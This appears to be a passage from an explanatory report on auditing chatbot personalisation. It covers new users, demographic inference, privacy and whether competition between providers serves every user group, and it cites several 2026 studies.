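### Users with no history

In Eldagla and colleagues' tests, adapting to a new user after five ratings made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the shared taste. Even with 50 ratings, adapting was no better.

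P-GenRM can use the preferences of similar users to score answers. Adding these to what it had inferred about the person raised accuracy on PRISM slightly in one comparison, from 66.7% to 68.1%. When it used only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 57.7%, well below that of the ordinary reward model.

The safest approach is to give newcomers the generic version and adapt it only as the system learns more about them. One of the seven methods that Diaconescu and colleagues tested does this by reducing the personal adjustment when it has little reliable information about the user. But people with rare tastes will then wait longest for good answers, because the generic version suits them worst. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) objects that minorities may have to do more work and reveal more about themselves to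 make a system understand them, with no guarantee that it will treat them better.

The bank can reduce that work by letting customers state what they want. A setting such as "explain every step" takes a few seconds to choose and works from the first conversation. It may also still suit the customer years later. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of good chatbot behaviour from two years earlier, 92% still agreed with them.

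### Guessing tastes from identity

A chatbot that infers a newcomer's tastes from their age, gender or nationality may serve them worse than a generic one. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, chatbots given only demographic information got an average rating of 52, compared with about 59 for the generic version. Adding a summary of the person's past conversations and ratings brought the average back up to 59.

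The result also depends on how the system learns who someone is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared cues such as a name and an explicit statement of gender. On average, models responded similarly to different cues for the same identity, but the gaps between groups changed with the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports similar inconsistency. For voice assistants, *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models made little use of the age and gender they could detect from a voice, but tailored their choices strongly once told the speaker's gender.

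An auditor should test personalisation with the cues the product actually receives. They should also report results separately for customers the system guesses wrong about, since personalisation is most likely to leave those customers worse off.

### Privacy

People are more willing to be asked about their preferences than to have a system infer them. On a scale from 0 to 100, Kirk and colleagues' participants gave an average acceptability of 74 to methods that use ratings or stated wishes, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or demographics. Participants found chat history useful but felt it gave them less control.

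A developer can also learn what tastes exist without knowing who holds them. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) extract the main directions of disagreement from anonymous ratings. They tested the method on simulated driving and robot tasks, so it may not work as well for chatbots. A new user also still has to answer some questions to get personalised results.

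Customers who don't want to share anything should still get a good generic service. The auditor should report results for these customers separately, before and after the bank introduces personalisation. If the bank puts all its effort into the personalised version, the generic one may get worse, which would hurt people with good reasons to hide who they are.

### Whether competition can serve everyone

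All this assumes that providers want to serve every group. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, ask whether competition could lead providers to do so even if they don't want to. In their example, a drug company's chatbot advises doctors. The company wants doctors to prescribe its drugs, while the doctors want to prescribe whatever works best. If a rival also offers a chatbot, each company has to give useful advice or lose doctors to the other.

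They prove that this can work for every user at once under two main conditions. Each provider must be able to offer each user a different model, and some positive combination of the providers' interests must roughly match each user's interests. Under these conditions, whenever no provider can do better by changing only its own strategy, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the providers have.

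Without personalisation, the guarantee fails. A provider with one public model may withhold information that would help one user because the same information would lead another to do something the provider dislikes. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which every provider does this and users learn nothing useful from any model.

They also checked the second condition on OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of models approximated the groups' views fairly well, and did better with more models, but some groups were harder to match than others. This supports the assumption about interests, but it doesn't test whether real companies would compete as the proof requires.

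The proof also assumes that users can tell which provider is best for them. A blind person who can't check a medicine label can't easily tell which tool reads it most accurately. Memory also makes switching harder, because a customer who leaves has to start again with a chatbot that has no record of them. Published results for each group would help people choose, and a profile that customers could take to another provider would make it easier to leave. Neither would help where every provider lacks the same information. If no company has enough recordings of people with severe dysarthria, those customers will be misheard whichever provider they choose.
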